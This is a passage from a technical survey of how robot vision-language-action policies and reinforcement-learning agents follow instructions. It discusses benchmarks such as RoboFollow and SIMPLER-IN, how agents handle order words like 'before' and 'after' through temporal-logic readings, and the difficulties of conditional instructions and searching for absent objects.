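This is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO averages 0.880 bits over four suites, which have 0, 0, 3.322 and 0.200 bits. The suite with 3.322 bits is Goal, where OpenVLA-OFT obeyed the swapped instructions.

A policy that sees only the scene has to pick one task per group. If no single behaviour satisfies two instructions, the policy can complete at most 6 of the 75 training tasks, or 8%.

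### Four test levels and two scores

RoboFollow's tests change the scene, the instruction or both. These examples come from its spatial scene, where several blocks look alike and the robot has to find the right one by its position:

| Level | Layout | Instruction | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | as in training | as in training | "the block to the right of the red ball" |
| L1 | objects swapped | as in training | the same words, after the red and green balls have changed places |
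| L2 | as in training | new combination of familiar words | "the block to the left of the red cylinder" |
| L3 | objects swapped | new combination of familiar words | "the block to the right of the green ball" |

The demonstrations include every movement that the tests require, so unfamiliar movements can't explain a failure. The levels aren't ordered by difficulty, and some policies do better at L3 than at L1.

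Guo and colleagues divide each task into up to three stages and give two scores. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place, route or branch of a condition, even if it then fumbles. The execution score measures whether it physically completes that step. A fifth of the score depends on stopping once the task is done. They also give a completion rate, which is closer to an ordinary success rate.

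RoboFollow tests nine policies fine-tuned on its demonstrations: seven VLA models and two world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. As a control, π0.5 was also given an empty instruction. Averaged over all scenes and levels, it scored 12.3% for intent, 8.9% for execution and 5.2% for completion, compared with 55.7%, 53.0% and 47.3% with the real instructions. In the spatial scene at L0, it completed 6.3% of episodes without an instruction. A policy therefore can't solve RoboFollow from the image alone.

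### What happens when the scene or the words change

The table gives intent scores for π0.5, for its predecessor π0 and for the control.

| Scene | Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relations | π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| | π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| | π0.5, empty instruction | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Colour, size and shape | π0 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
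| | π0.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| | π0.5, empty instruction | 16.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 19.3 |
| Route and final orientation | π0 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| | π0.5 | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| | π0.5, empty instruction | 6.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Logic | π0 | 84.1 | 26.5 | 36.6 | 23.2 |
| | π0.5 | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |
| | π0.5, empty instruction | 20.4 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 3.7 |

In the spatial scene, π0's score falls from 98.2% to 0.0% when the objects swap places and the instruction stays the same. It must have been using the instruction at L0, because 16 tasks share that scene and it picked the right one nearly every time. It had probably learned to link each sentence to a fixed spot on the table, so when the red ball moved, it still treated "to the right of the red ball" as the old spot. Six of the nine policies scored 0.0% on this test, although one of them, OpenVLA-OFT,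 had scored only 9.8% at L0.

The route scene has a similar problem with wording. Its instructions include a route, such as "avoid passing over the red slab". At L2, the instructions describe the same route in different words, such as "pass over the green slab", and may reword the orientation too. The required behaviour is the same as in training, but no policy completed more than 2% of these episodes.

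The logic scene combines three forms of instruction: two actions in a set order, a negation, and an "if … else" choice based on the state of the scene. At L1, a test may remove the cube from a bowl, making a condition that held during training false, so the robot has to follow the "else" branch. π0.5 falls from 84.1% at L0 to 34.0%, 33.6% and 22.9% at the other levels. Its execution scores there are only about three points lower than its intent scores, so most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong action and little from executing it badly. The published scores pool the three forms, so readers can't tell whether order, negation or conditions caused the most trouble.

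### A backbone that understands the scene

The vision-language model inside a VLA model, its backbone, might not understand what it sees. Guo and colleagues tested this with 20 questions about the scene with objects of different colours, sizes and shapes, such as what colour the rightmost cube was. The backbone of the fine-tuned π0.5 answered 3 correctly, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a stronger vision-language model, answered 19.

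They then built a policy on Qwen3-VL-4B and fine-tuned it on the same scene. Its intent score was 67.9% at L0, 6.3% at L1, 31.1% at L2 and 14.8% at L3, compared with 93.6%, 75.7%, 37.8% and 45.8% for π0.5 fine-tuned on the same data. A backbone that could answer questions about the scene was therefore not enough to make the robot follow instructions about it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone, because the two policies also generate movements differently and had different earlier robot training, and the Qwen policy was weaker even at L0.

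Other remedies failed too. Training the Qwen policy on questions and answers alongside the demonstrations didn't close the gap, and neither did the LangForce training method. A technique that amplifies the instruction's influence on each movement lowered π0.5's score at L0 from 93.6% to 55.9%, and to 43.6% at a stronger setting. Doubling the demonstrations per task left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 55 points. Using five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but barely changed the L2 score.

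Guo and colleagues didn't test more varied training layouts, which may be the most important of the limits they list for the benchmark. Each training task kept the same layout apart from shifts of 1–2 cm, so the robot had to tell the sentences apart but never had to work out what "to the right of" means. High scene entropy forces a policy to use the instruction, but the policy can still treat it as a label. Training on scenes in which the same sentence leads to different places would prevent that.

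The benchmark also uses simple objects and short tasks, mostly in simulation. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so the drop may be partly because the new tasks were harder.

### Details that only the instruction provides

An instruction can also specify how to do a task that the scene already makes obvious. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first tested such details as corrections, rerunning failed episodes from the same start. For three general-purpose VLA models, retrying with a different random seed turned 28.2% of the failures into successes. Adding a written correction did so for 12.8%, and adding the same correction with its content reversed did so for 11.8%. The models gained little or nothing from the correction's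 meaning, and any extra text seems to have made them perform worse.

Since a robot can often succeed without following such details, Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, a set of three simulated tasks in which only the instruction contains the necessary detail. In Path, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction gives the open side. In Grasp, the robot must take the carrot by its green or orange end. In Place, it must put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel. Each option is correct in half of the episodes, so a policy that ignores the detail should match it in about 50% of its successful Grasp and Place episodes.

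The five published models in the test matched the instruction in 54.5% of successful Grasp episodes and 52.5% of successful Place episodes. They matched it in 0% of successful Path episodes, because the gripper passed over the barrier every time it reached the carrot.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Robot datasets usually attach one sentence to a whole episode, so the words stay the same while the movements change. They added a sentence for each segment of an episode, describing how the robot moves in it. In about 84% of tests, models trained on these sentences moved in the direction a correction specified, compared with about 53% for models trained without them. On SIMPLER-IN, however, the models trained with the added sentences still scored 0% in Path, 35.3% in Grasp and 44.4% in Place. The added sentences mostly described directions of movement and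 rarely mentioned which part of an object to grasp or which side to approach from.

The experiments used one robot model in one simulator on short tasks, with 24 episodes per task and model. The added sentences also altered both what the instructions described and how often the instructions changed, so the study can't separate the two effects.

### How rare the words are in training data

Order words, conditions and negation are scarce in robot data. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, examined the instructions in several widely used datasets. Fewer than 1% contained a negation, and conditions were similarly rare, though instructions with several steps were common. RT-1, a large set of kitchen tasks, pairs 3.7 million recorded commands with only 577 different sentences, built from 49 words. They include "left", "right" and "and",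 but not "before", "after", "then", "if", "not" or "or", and no number words. A VLA model's backbone has been trained on ordinary text that contains all the missing words, but RT-1 has no examples that link them to movements.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a world-action model from the robotics company AgiBot, can be used to compare how often a kind of word occurs with how well the robot follows it. Its developers gave a real robot 59 pick-and-place instructions, five times each, in scenes with several possible targets. In each trial, they counted the instruction as followed if the robot touched only the specified object or container.

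| Kind of word | Share of training instructions | Followed, picking | Followed, placing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0.96% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Shape | 0.67% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Order | 0.13% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

"Order" here means position in a row, as in "second from the left", not sequence in time. The robot followed the rarest words worst, but the developers present this only as an association. Finding the second object from the left requires counting along a row, which may be hard however many examples the robot sees. Shape words are rarer than size words, yet the robot followed shape words better.

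## Order words: before, after and then

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn what "before" and "after" mean. In a 2020 experiment, a small agent followed instructions containing either word in almost every episode, in a room that held little besides the objects it had to visit. In 2023, a much larger agent built on a pretrained language model succeeded on only about a fifth of its "then" and "after" instructions, although it had mastered each half separately.

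An agent can fail to follow an order word for three reasons. The sentence may name the events in a different order from the one the agent must follow, the agent's encoding of the sentence may lose the order of the words, or the agent may lose track of what it has already done.

### What the words require

Let $a$ and $b$ be any two events. Read strictly, "a before b" means

$$(\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a) \land \mathsf{F}b.$$

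The first part requires $a$ and forbids $b$ until $a$ has happened. The second part requires $b$. "b after a" can mean exactly the same, but it also has a weaker reading,

$$\mathsf{F}(a \land \mathsf{F}b),$$

which asks only that $b$ follow $a$ at some point. Someone who promises to ring a friend after dinner keeps the promise even if she also rang that morning.

Four short traces show where the readings differ:

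| Trace | No $b$ until $a$: $\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$ | $b$ follows $a$: $\mathsf{F}(a \land \mathsf{F}b)$ | Strict: $(\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a) \land \mathsf{F}b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$, $b$ | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| $b$, $a$ | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| $b$, $a$, $b$ | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| $a$ | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The strict reading accepts a trace exactly when both of the others do. All three agree on the first two traces, so an episode in which the agent does each thing once can't show which reading the checker uses. The third trace can, and agents easily produce traces like it. An agent that moves back and forth between two objects without tracking which it has visited will eventually go to $b$, then $a$, then $b$ again. A checker with the weak reading passes that trace for both "b after a" and "a after b", the same problem as in CrafText's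 furnace example.

The phrase "a, then b" is closest to the weak reading, since it doesn't rule out an earlier $b$. It sometimes also means that $b$ should come directly after $a$, which neither formula requires. Longer instructions nest the same pattern. For example, CrafText has a sample instruction to collect coal, then gather wood, then place a stone. With $c$, $w$ and $s$ for these events, its weak reading is $\mathsf{F}(c \land \mathsf{F}(w \land \mathsf{F}s))$.

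Some instructions fix only part of the order. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to visit a box and a purple door, and then a grey door. The agent may visit the box and the purple door in either order, as long as the grey door comes last.

Chains of order words can also be ambiguous. *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni, 2020) groups them from the left, so "A before B after C" means "(A before B) after C" and the agent must go to C, A and B in that order. Grouping from the right would also allow A, C, B.

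### When the sentence names the second event first

English can name two events in either order, whichever comes first in time:

| Wording | Named first | Done first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ before $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| before $b$, $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| $b$ after $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| after $a$, $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| $a$, then $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |

Moving the order word to the front of the sentence swaps the order in which the events are mentioned but not the order in which they happen. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a test of how language models draw conclusions from connecting words, uses this. Its events have invented names such as "Wugfest" and "Daxday", so a model can't rely on knowing which usually comes first.

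An agent that does things in the order they are mentioned gets three of the five rows right without reading the order word. This is a reasonable guess about ordinary text, but it is often wrong. In one set of news articles, the event mentioned first happened second in roughly 30–40% of pairs, according to *Improving Temporal Relation Extraction with a Globally Acquired Statistical Resource* (2018). In 1971 the psychologist Eve Clark described some young children who also act out the first-mentioned event first, whatever the order word.

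Much of the evidence about agents comes from BabyAI, a grid world with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, where the agent sees only nearby squares. Its instructions use a small, fixed part of English. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) lists "and", "then" and "after" among the connecting words in these instructions.

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, turned BabyAI into a text game in which the agent reads lines such as "You see a red box 2 steps right" and picks one of six actions. The agent was Flan-T5, a pretrained language model with 780 million parameters, which they trained further with PPO for 1.5 million steps. The training tasks included going to an object, picking one up, unlocking a door, and following two-part instructions of the form "pick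 up A then go to B" or "go to B after you pick up A". Every room held eight irrelevant objects.

| Agent | "then" | "after" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 with reinforcement learning | 0.22 ± 0.11 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
| Flan-T5 without it | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.05 |
| Small text-game agent trained from scratch | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |

The figures are success rates with 99% confidence intervals, and random actions scored 0.04. Carta and colleagues suggest that "then" is easier because the agent performs the actions in the order the sentence names them. The scores alone don't establish this, because the interval for "then" runs from 0.11 to 0.33 and contains the interval for "after".

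A second test supports the idea better. Carta and colleagues used one scene, with a blue ball to the left and a red box to the right, and tracked how likely the agent was to choose each action during training. The instruction was either to pick up the blue ball then go to the red box, or to go to the red box after picking up the blue ball. Turning left is correct for both. The agent learned this quickly for "then", though it wavered for a while. For "after" it hesitated from the start and ended up favouring the wrong direction, as it would if it were heading for the object named first. Because the test used only one scene, it illustrates the habit but doesn't show how common it is.

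Neither test shows whether the agent understood the order words. The two wordings are paraphrases, and in both the agent picks something up first and goes somewhere second, so it could learn that sequence without ever reading "then" or "after". The comparison is useful for measuring what happens when the sentence reverses the order of mention, but the two wordings are not a minimal pair.

Carta and colleagues also gave the trained agent new instructions that join two pick-ups, such as "pick up the green key then pick up the red box". Both verbs are the same, so the agent needs the order word to tell which object comes first. It succeeded in 12% of episodes (±6 points), compared with 5% (±5) for random actions. But the agent also had to put down the first object before it could pick up the second, which the other two-part tasks never required.

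The agent's average success rate across all its tasks was 0.89, despite its poor performance on two-part instructions. If the five task types were weighted equally, a score of about 0.2 on one type would limit the average to 0.84, even with perfect scores on the other four. Carta and colleagues explain that easy tasks finish sooner and so make up more of the sample. This imbalance also gives the agent less practice at two-part tasks during training.

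Language models may also have biases about the order words. *From Vision to Language* (2026) tested models that choose between a correct and an incorrect caption for a video. Without the video, Qwen chose correctly in 82% of the items with "before" and 42% of those with "after", and a second model showed a similar gap (75% and 36%). Since the models couldn't see the order of events, their preferences must have come from the text. A difference between an agent's scores on "before" and "after" could therefore come partly from its language model.

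### When two sentences use the same words

"Go to the ball before the box" and "go to the box before the ball" contain the same words but require visiting the objects in opposite orders. An encoder that records which words occur, but not their order, gives both instructions the same vector. The policy then behaves the same way under both, so it gets at least one wrong.

Exposing every shortcut takes four sentences. The table compares two imaginary agents. The word-counting agent detects which words are present and has learned to go to the ball first if the sentence contains "before" and to the box first if it contains "after". The order-of-mention agent goes to the first object named in the sentence.

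| Instruction | Go first to | Word-counting agent | Order-of-mention agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ball before box | ball | right | right |
| box before ball | box | wrong | right |
| ball after box | box | right | wrong |
| box after ball | ball | wrong | wrong |

Each agent gets a different half of the sentences right. Swapping the nouns reveals the error of the word-counting agent, and replacing "before" with "after" reveals the error of the agent that follows the order of mention. If the ball always comes first in the training sentences, the training set contains only the first and third rows, and the word-counting agent is right every time.

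Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a word-counting agent of this kind. In their simulated world, an agent pushes coloured objects around until a statement about them becomes true, such as that a cyan ball is behind the green sphere. They expanded 600 instructions to more than 10,000 using synonyms and paraphrases. One agent read each instruction word by word with a recurrent network. The word-counting agent received only a "bag of words", meaning the count of each word divided by the length of the sentence.

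The bag-of-words agent learned faster at first, probably because a recurrent network is harder to train. It then levelled off at about eight completed instructions per 100-step episode, while the agent that read the words in order did much better. In a related test, the agent that read the words in order reached 21.5. Word order therefore started to matter only once the agent had learned the basic skills. The instructions concerned positions ("behind", "left of"), so the experiment shows that losing word order hurts performance in general, but doesn't test order in time.

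An encoding can also keep the order of the words in a form the agent can't use. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate network to compress each instruction into a vector and then rebuild the instruction from it. The network made no errors, so the vector contained everything in the sentence, including word order. Yet an agent that received this vector completed only 6.3 training instructions per episode.

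Either problem could affect CrafText's PPO-T, whose policy sees only one DistilBERT vector per instruction. DistilBERT does take the positions of words into account, so "a before b" and "b before a" won't get identical vectors. What matters for learning is how different they are. Suppose that the first layer after DistilBERT multiplies the sentence vector by a matrix of weights $W$. When the agent earns a reward under the first sentence, whose vector is $e_1$, training changes $W$ by $\eta\, g\, e_1^{\top}$, where $g$ is the direction in which the layer's output should move and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The layer's output then changes by

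$$\eta\, g\,(e_1 \cdot e_1) \text{ under the first sentence}, \qquad \eta\, g\,(e_1 \cdot e_2) \text{ under the second}.$$

If the vectors for the two sentences have the same length, the change for the second sentence is the change for the first multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With a cosine of 0.98, 98% of what the agent learns from "a before b" carries over to "b before a", which demands the opposite. The agent can still learn from the small difference that remains, but it has to undo most of what it learns from each sentence.

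No one seems to have published a measurement of how far DistilBERT's vectors separate "a before b" from "b before a" inside an agent, which would settle this. The nearest evidence comes from language research. *Out of Order* (2020) examined models trained to judge whether two questions mean the same. Shuffling the words of one question left more than 83% of the models' correct answers unchanged. A second set of models, which rate how similar two sentences are, gave shuffled sentences scores that closely matched those for intact ones. This suggests that such models can do their tasks with little use of word order. However, a shuffled question still hints at its original meaning, while "b before a" is a well-formed phrase with a different meaning from "a before b".

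*Sentence Smith* (2025) describes a fairer test, which changes a sentence's meaning but keeps it grammatical. For example, it changes "the snake bites the tiger" to "the tiger bites the snake", then checks whether an encoder places a paraphrase of the original closer to the changed sentence than to the original. Order words could be tested the same way, but the sentences need to be chosen carefully. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes pairs with "before" among the controls for its study of the language model Llama-3.2-3B. One pair, "They arrived before the show started" and "The show started before they arrived", would suit an agent test. Another changes "She ate breakfast before work" to "She ate work before breakfast", and an encoder might separate those two only because the second is nonsense.

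The angle between two vectors wouldn't be enough by itself. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) warns that the cosine of that angle need not reveal what structure a vector holds. A better test would train a simple classifier on all four sentences for many pairs of events, to tell from the vector alone which event comes first, and then try it on pairs it hasn't seen. If the classifier succeeds, the vector contains the order and the fault lies in how the policy uses it.

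### Keeping track of what is done

Even an agent that has read the sentence correctly needs to know, at each step, whether it has finished the first part. van der Meer and colleagues built BabyAI levels that test this with few other difficulties. The agent has to visit objects in a set order, and reaching the later object first ends the episode without reward, so the levels use the strict reading. The room has no other objects. The agent, which is small, reads the instruction word by word with a recurrent network, combines it with the view using FiLM layers, and has a second recurrent network as memory. Unlike CrafText's PPO-T, it learns its own encoding of the instruction during training.

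| Level | Instructions | Success | Failed | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEFORE | two objects, "before" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MIXED-2 | two objects, "before" or "after" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MIXED-3 | three objects, "before" or "after" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| BEFORE (REPEAT) | two objects, "before", some to visit two or three times | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

An agent can solve the BEFORE level without knowing the word, because every instruction uses "before" and the object named first must always be visited first. MIXED-2 tests whether the agent knows the order words. It draws its objects at random, so all four kinds of sentence from the ball-and-box table occur, and an agent that counted words or followed the order of mention would fail in about half of the episodes. This agent almost never failed, so a small network trained only by reinforcement learning can learn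 the difference between "before" and "after" if the visits are easy and the wrong order earns nothing.

The level with repeated visits is harder, but most of the extra failures there happen because the agent runs out of time. The agent goes to the wrong object too early in 8% of episodes.

van der Meer and colleagues also looked at whether the agent's memory holds a record of progress. They used a diagnostic classifier, which is a simple linear function that tries to predict some fact from the numbers inside a network. Here the fact is which object the agent should be heading for. Under "go to the green ball before go to the green box", the right answer is "green ball" until the agent reaches the ball and "green box" from then on. In one version of the agent, called Aware, the classifier was part of training, with the loss

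$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}} - \beta \sum_{c} y_c \log p_c.$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss. In the second, $y_c$ is 1 for the current target and 0 for every other object, $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to object $c$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The second term pushes the agent to keep in its memory, in an easily readable form, the stage of the task that a task automaton would record.

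The classifier reliably predicted the Aware agent's target. A classifier trained afterwards on the ordinary agent's memory did less well, even though that agent performed just as well on the two-object levels. The ordinary agent may keep its record in a form that is harder for a linear classifier to decode, or it may use some other cue, and this test can't distinguish the two possibilities.

The benefit appeared with unfamiliar objects. Van der Meer and colleagues replaced one of the two objects with a type the agent had never seen, so it had to work out by elimination which object was meant. On MIXED-2, the ordinary agent's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.12, and the Aware agent's fell to 0.25. When the new object also had a new colour, the ordinary agent scored 0.14 and the Aware agent 0.40. Asking the Aware agent for its prediction at most three times per episode, instead of at every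 step, worked about as well, with success rates of 0.33 and 0.43 on the two tests.

On the harder levels, the Aware agent often kept away from the familiar object, whose turn had not come, but never reached the unfamiliar one. It seems to have followed the order but failed to recognise its target. Success rate alone would not distinguish this from a failure to follow the order.

The agent that Carta and colleagues trained had a much shorter memory. Its prompt contained only the last three observations and the last two actions. For "pick up A then go to B" that is enough, because while the agent holds A, every observation includes a line such as "You carry a blue ball", which shows that the first step is done. For "pick up A then pick up B" the agent has to put A down, and three steps later the prompt no longer contains any sign that it ever held A. If B is further away than that, the agent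 can't tell that it has already picked up A, and may well pick it up again. This could happen even if the agent understood "then", and may explain part of its 12% score on those instructions.

The need for memory grows with the length of the task. In the two-object levels, the successful agent took about 11 steps per episode. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* reports that the expert demonstrations for BabyAI's GoToSeq level, the source of the grey door instruction, average 73 steps, with a standard deviation of 52.

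### Order words in 2025 and 2026

Results on order words from the past two years are harder to interpret than those from 2020, because most of them don't report "before", "after" and "then" separately. CrafText's Conditional category and RoboFollow's logic scene are examples.

Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct test of reading alone. Their instructions about order cover 64 situations recorded with a real robot, and the language model has to return the right actions in the right order. Since it gives the whole sequence at once, it needs no memory of what it has done. Each instruction is also reworded without changing its meaning, and altered so that its meaning changes, for example by reversing the order. The model passes a rewording if its answers to the original and the reworded instruction are both correct and the same. It passes an alteration if both answers are correct and different.

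All four models did better on rewordings than on changes. A model that sometimes overlooks the changed word would show this pattern, since repeating its first answer is right after a rewording and wrong after a change. But the comparison also includes the benchmark's instructions about inhibition, exclusion and number, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for order alone. Three of the four models have only 7 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the strongest current models may well do better.

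A robot experiment in *APT* shows how much it can help an agent to receive instructions one at a time. The robot has two jobs. One is to put certain items from the table into a storage box and close it, and the other is to pick up an object and place it somewhere. When the experimenters gave the instructions separately, in each order half the time, the VLA model π0.5 did about as well as a policy trained with the paper's method, at least with wordings both had seen in training. When they put both jobs in one prompt, π0.5 failed and the other policy succeeded.

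The order and the movements were the same in both cases. With separate instructions, the person decides what comes next and notices when the first job is done, whereas with a single prompt the robot has to do both. The experiment doesn't show which of the two was too hard for π0.5. Even the policy that succeeded sometimes moved on to the next job before finishing the current one, which suggests that the difficulty was in noticing when a job is done.

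BabyAI could still be used to test how current agents handle each order word. *Minari* (2026), a library of reinforcement-learning datasets, now contains 170 BabyAI datasets covering every level of the game. Each level has two versions, one where the agent sees only its surroundings and one where it sees the whole grid. Comparing them would show how much of an agent's difficulty comes from not seeing the objects. The demonstrations come from a scripted program that solves every level, so a low score could not mean that the task was impossible.

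## Conditions: if, otherwise and only when needed

With a conditional instruction, such as "if you have coal, build a furnace; otherwise, collect wood", the right actions depend on a fact that the agent has to find out, whereas an instruction with "before" specifies from the start what the agent has to do. Agents can fail by picking the wrong branch, but in the largest experiment on conditions, they failed most episodes even when the instruction named only the correct branch.

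### Four steps

Let $c$ be "the agent has coal", $f$ "build a furnace" and $w$ "collect wood". If the condition refers to the start of the episode, the instruction means

$$(c \land \mathsf{F}f) \lor (\lnot c \land \mathsf{F}w).$$

However, the word "if" doesn't specify when to check the condition. An agent that starts without coal could mine some on its way to the trees, and whoever writes the checker has to decide whether it must then make a furnace. Other conditions apply all the time. *Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following* (2025) uses household instructions such as "If the temperature is high, open the window". The surroundings change, so the agent has to keep checking. With $h$ for a high temperature and $o$ for opening the window, this instruction is $\mathsf{G}(\lnot h \lor \mathsf{F}o)$.

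Under either reading, the agent must do four things. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | gets to where it can see the evidence | 0.80 |
| Judgement | decides whether the condition holds | 0.90 |
| Choice | picks the branch that matches | 0.95 |
| Execution | carries out that branch | 0.70 |

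The product is $0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 0.48$, so the agent fails more than half of its episodes even though no step fails more than 30% of the time.

This estimate is slightly too pessimistic, because an agent can end up on the right branch by luck. For example, it can misjudge the condition and then choose the wrong branch for that judgement, so that the two errors cancel. If the condition holds in half of the episodes and the agent guesses when it finds no evidence, the chance of being on the right branch is $0.8\,(0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.788$, and the success rate is 0.55. An agent that never checks the condition and always takes the same branch has a success rate of 0.35.

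Looking adds much less reward when one branch is common. If the condition holds in 80% of episodes, an agent that always takes the "if" branch gets 0.56, while one that looks, and takes the "if" branch when it finds nothing, gets 0.59. As with order words, training here gives almost no extra reward for reading the sentence.

### Looking before acting

An agent can check its inventory to see whether it has coal, but it has to walk to the lake to see whether there is coal there, and the walk may bring it no closer to either of the instruction's goals.

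Researchers study this problem in T-shaped mazes, where the goal is in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. *MATE* (2026) describes a version in which the best policy walks left to read the cue and then right to the junction. If this detour takes 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, it multiplies the eventual reward by 0.82. Before the agent has learned what the cue means, it picks the correct arm half of the time whether it looks or not. Counting the reward for going straight to the correct arm as 1, it earns 0.50 on average without looking and 0.41 if it looks, so training discourages the detour. The agent earns 0.82 from the detour only once it has learned to use the cue.

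Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it has found them. Their method trains the two abilities separately. During training, each kitchen has a label, which lets the robot learn where things are and practise cooking before it can search well. It then learns to search for the information that the label supplied. The method earned 90% more reward than earlier ones in tasks where the agent can explore for a whole episode before its reward starts to count.

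A better memory doesn't solve the problem. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) distinguish remembering a cue from learning that it was worth fetching. They measure the difficulty of the second by how many steps pass before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. In their maze with a detour to fetch the cue, this delay lasts the whole episode, up to 500 steps. Agents built on Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could remember a cue for 1,500 steps when it appeared at the start of the maze, but they were no better than older recurrent networks at learning from rewards that came long after the action.

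### Proving that something is absent

The "otherwise" branch often applies because something isn't there. Suppose that an object is present half of the time, and that if present it is equally likely to be in any of ten places. An agent that checks them one by one needs 5.5 looks on average to find it, but ten to establish that it is missing. After five empty places, the chance that the object is present is still

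$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If the agent also overlooks the object one time in ten, a 9% chance remains after it has checked all ten places.

In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement in scans of real buildings. Each test pairs an instruction that names an object in a certain room with one that names a plausible object that isn't there. The agent has to go to the room, search it, and report whether it found the object. They adapted DUET, an existing navigation agent, which reached the right room in 53.8% of episodes and also gave the right answer in 33.8%. It was therefore right about 63% of the times it reached the room, whereas giving the same answer every time would be right about 50% of the time.

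DUET saw only about 70% of the objects in the room on average. Su and colleagues blame the training demonstrations, since there are many reasonable ways to search a room and no signal marks the end of a search. Their own system uses a language model to search the room. Its best version reached the room in 62.6% of episodes and answered correctly in 41.4%, or about 66% of those in which it reached the room. Most of the gain therefore came from finding the room.

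A robot can take longer when the target is hidden than when the target is absent. In tests with a real robot that fetches objects, *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) reports an average of 134 seconds when the target was visible, 175 when it was absent and 209 when it was in a covered container, with five trials of each.

Searching more can also produce false finds. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) compared ways for a robot to look for objects in stored images, using scans of eight apartments. When a language model decided from written captions, the system rejected only about 9% of absent objects. The model might infer, for example, that there was dish soap because a caption mentioned a sink. Retrieving the five most promising images and checking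 them with an object detector raised the rejection rate to 92.5%. Running the detector on every image took about five minutes per 1,000 images and rejected only 67.6% of absent objects, because each extra image is another chance to mistake something for the target. If the errors are independent, one false alarm per 2,500 images would cause a false find in about a third of searches through 1,000 images.

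### Conditions on what is visible and on what the task needs

Brooks, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning of Implicit and Explicit Control Flow in Instructions*, removed the search step and most of the execution step. Their agent saw all of a small Minecraft-like grid, and a separately trained worker carried out its commands, such as "mine iron". The instructions were short programs with "if", "else" and "while", written in a fixed code instead of English. The conditions compared amounts, for example whether the grid held more iron than gold. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the program, and mining or selling anything out of turn ended the episode.

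Brooks and colleagues trained networks on programs of up to 10 lines and tested them on programs of 11 to 50. Three comparison networks failed on the longer programs, and one of them ended up ignoring the instruction and learning which subtasks were common. Their network did much better. It keeps a pointer to the current line and learns to recognise the line it should jump to, such as the end of an "if" block, instead of learning how many lines to jump. Judging conditions and choosing branches can therefore be hard even when the agent can see everything and has the skills.

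An agent can't check a condition about what a task needs just by looking. One of CrafText's examples asks the agent to craft only a sword or only a pickaxe, depending on which the construction requires. An event $x$ is needed for a goal $g$ if no possible trace from the current state reaches $g$ without $x$ happening first, which means that no such trace satisfies $\lnot x\,\mathsf{U}\,g$. A player with an empty inventory needs a pickaxe to build a stone wall, because it can't mine stone by hand. A player who already carries enough stone doesn't need one, and a wooden wall requires neither tool. To choose correctly, the agent has to know the rules of the game, its inventory and what it is going to build. CrafText doesn't score this, because the scenarios in its Conditional category test order.

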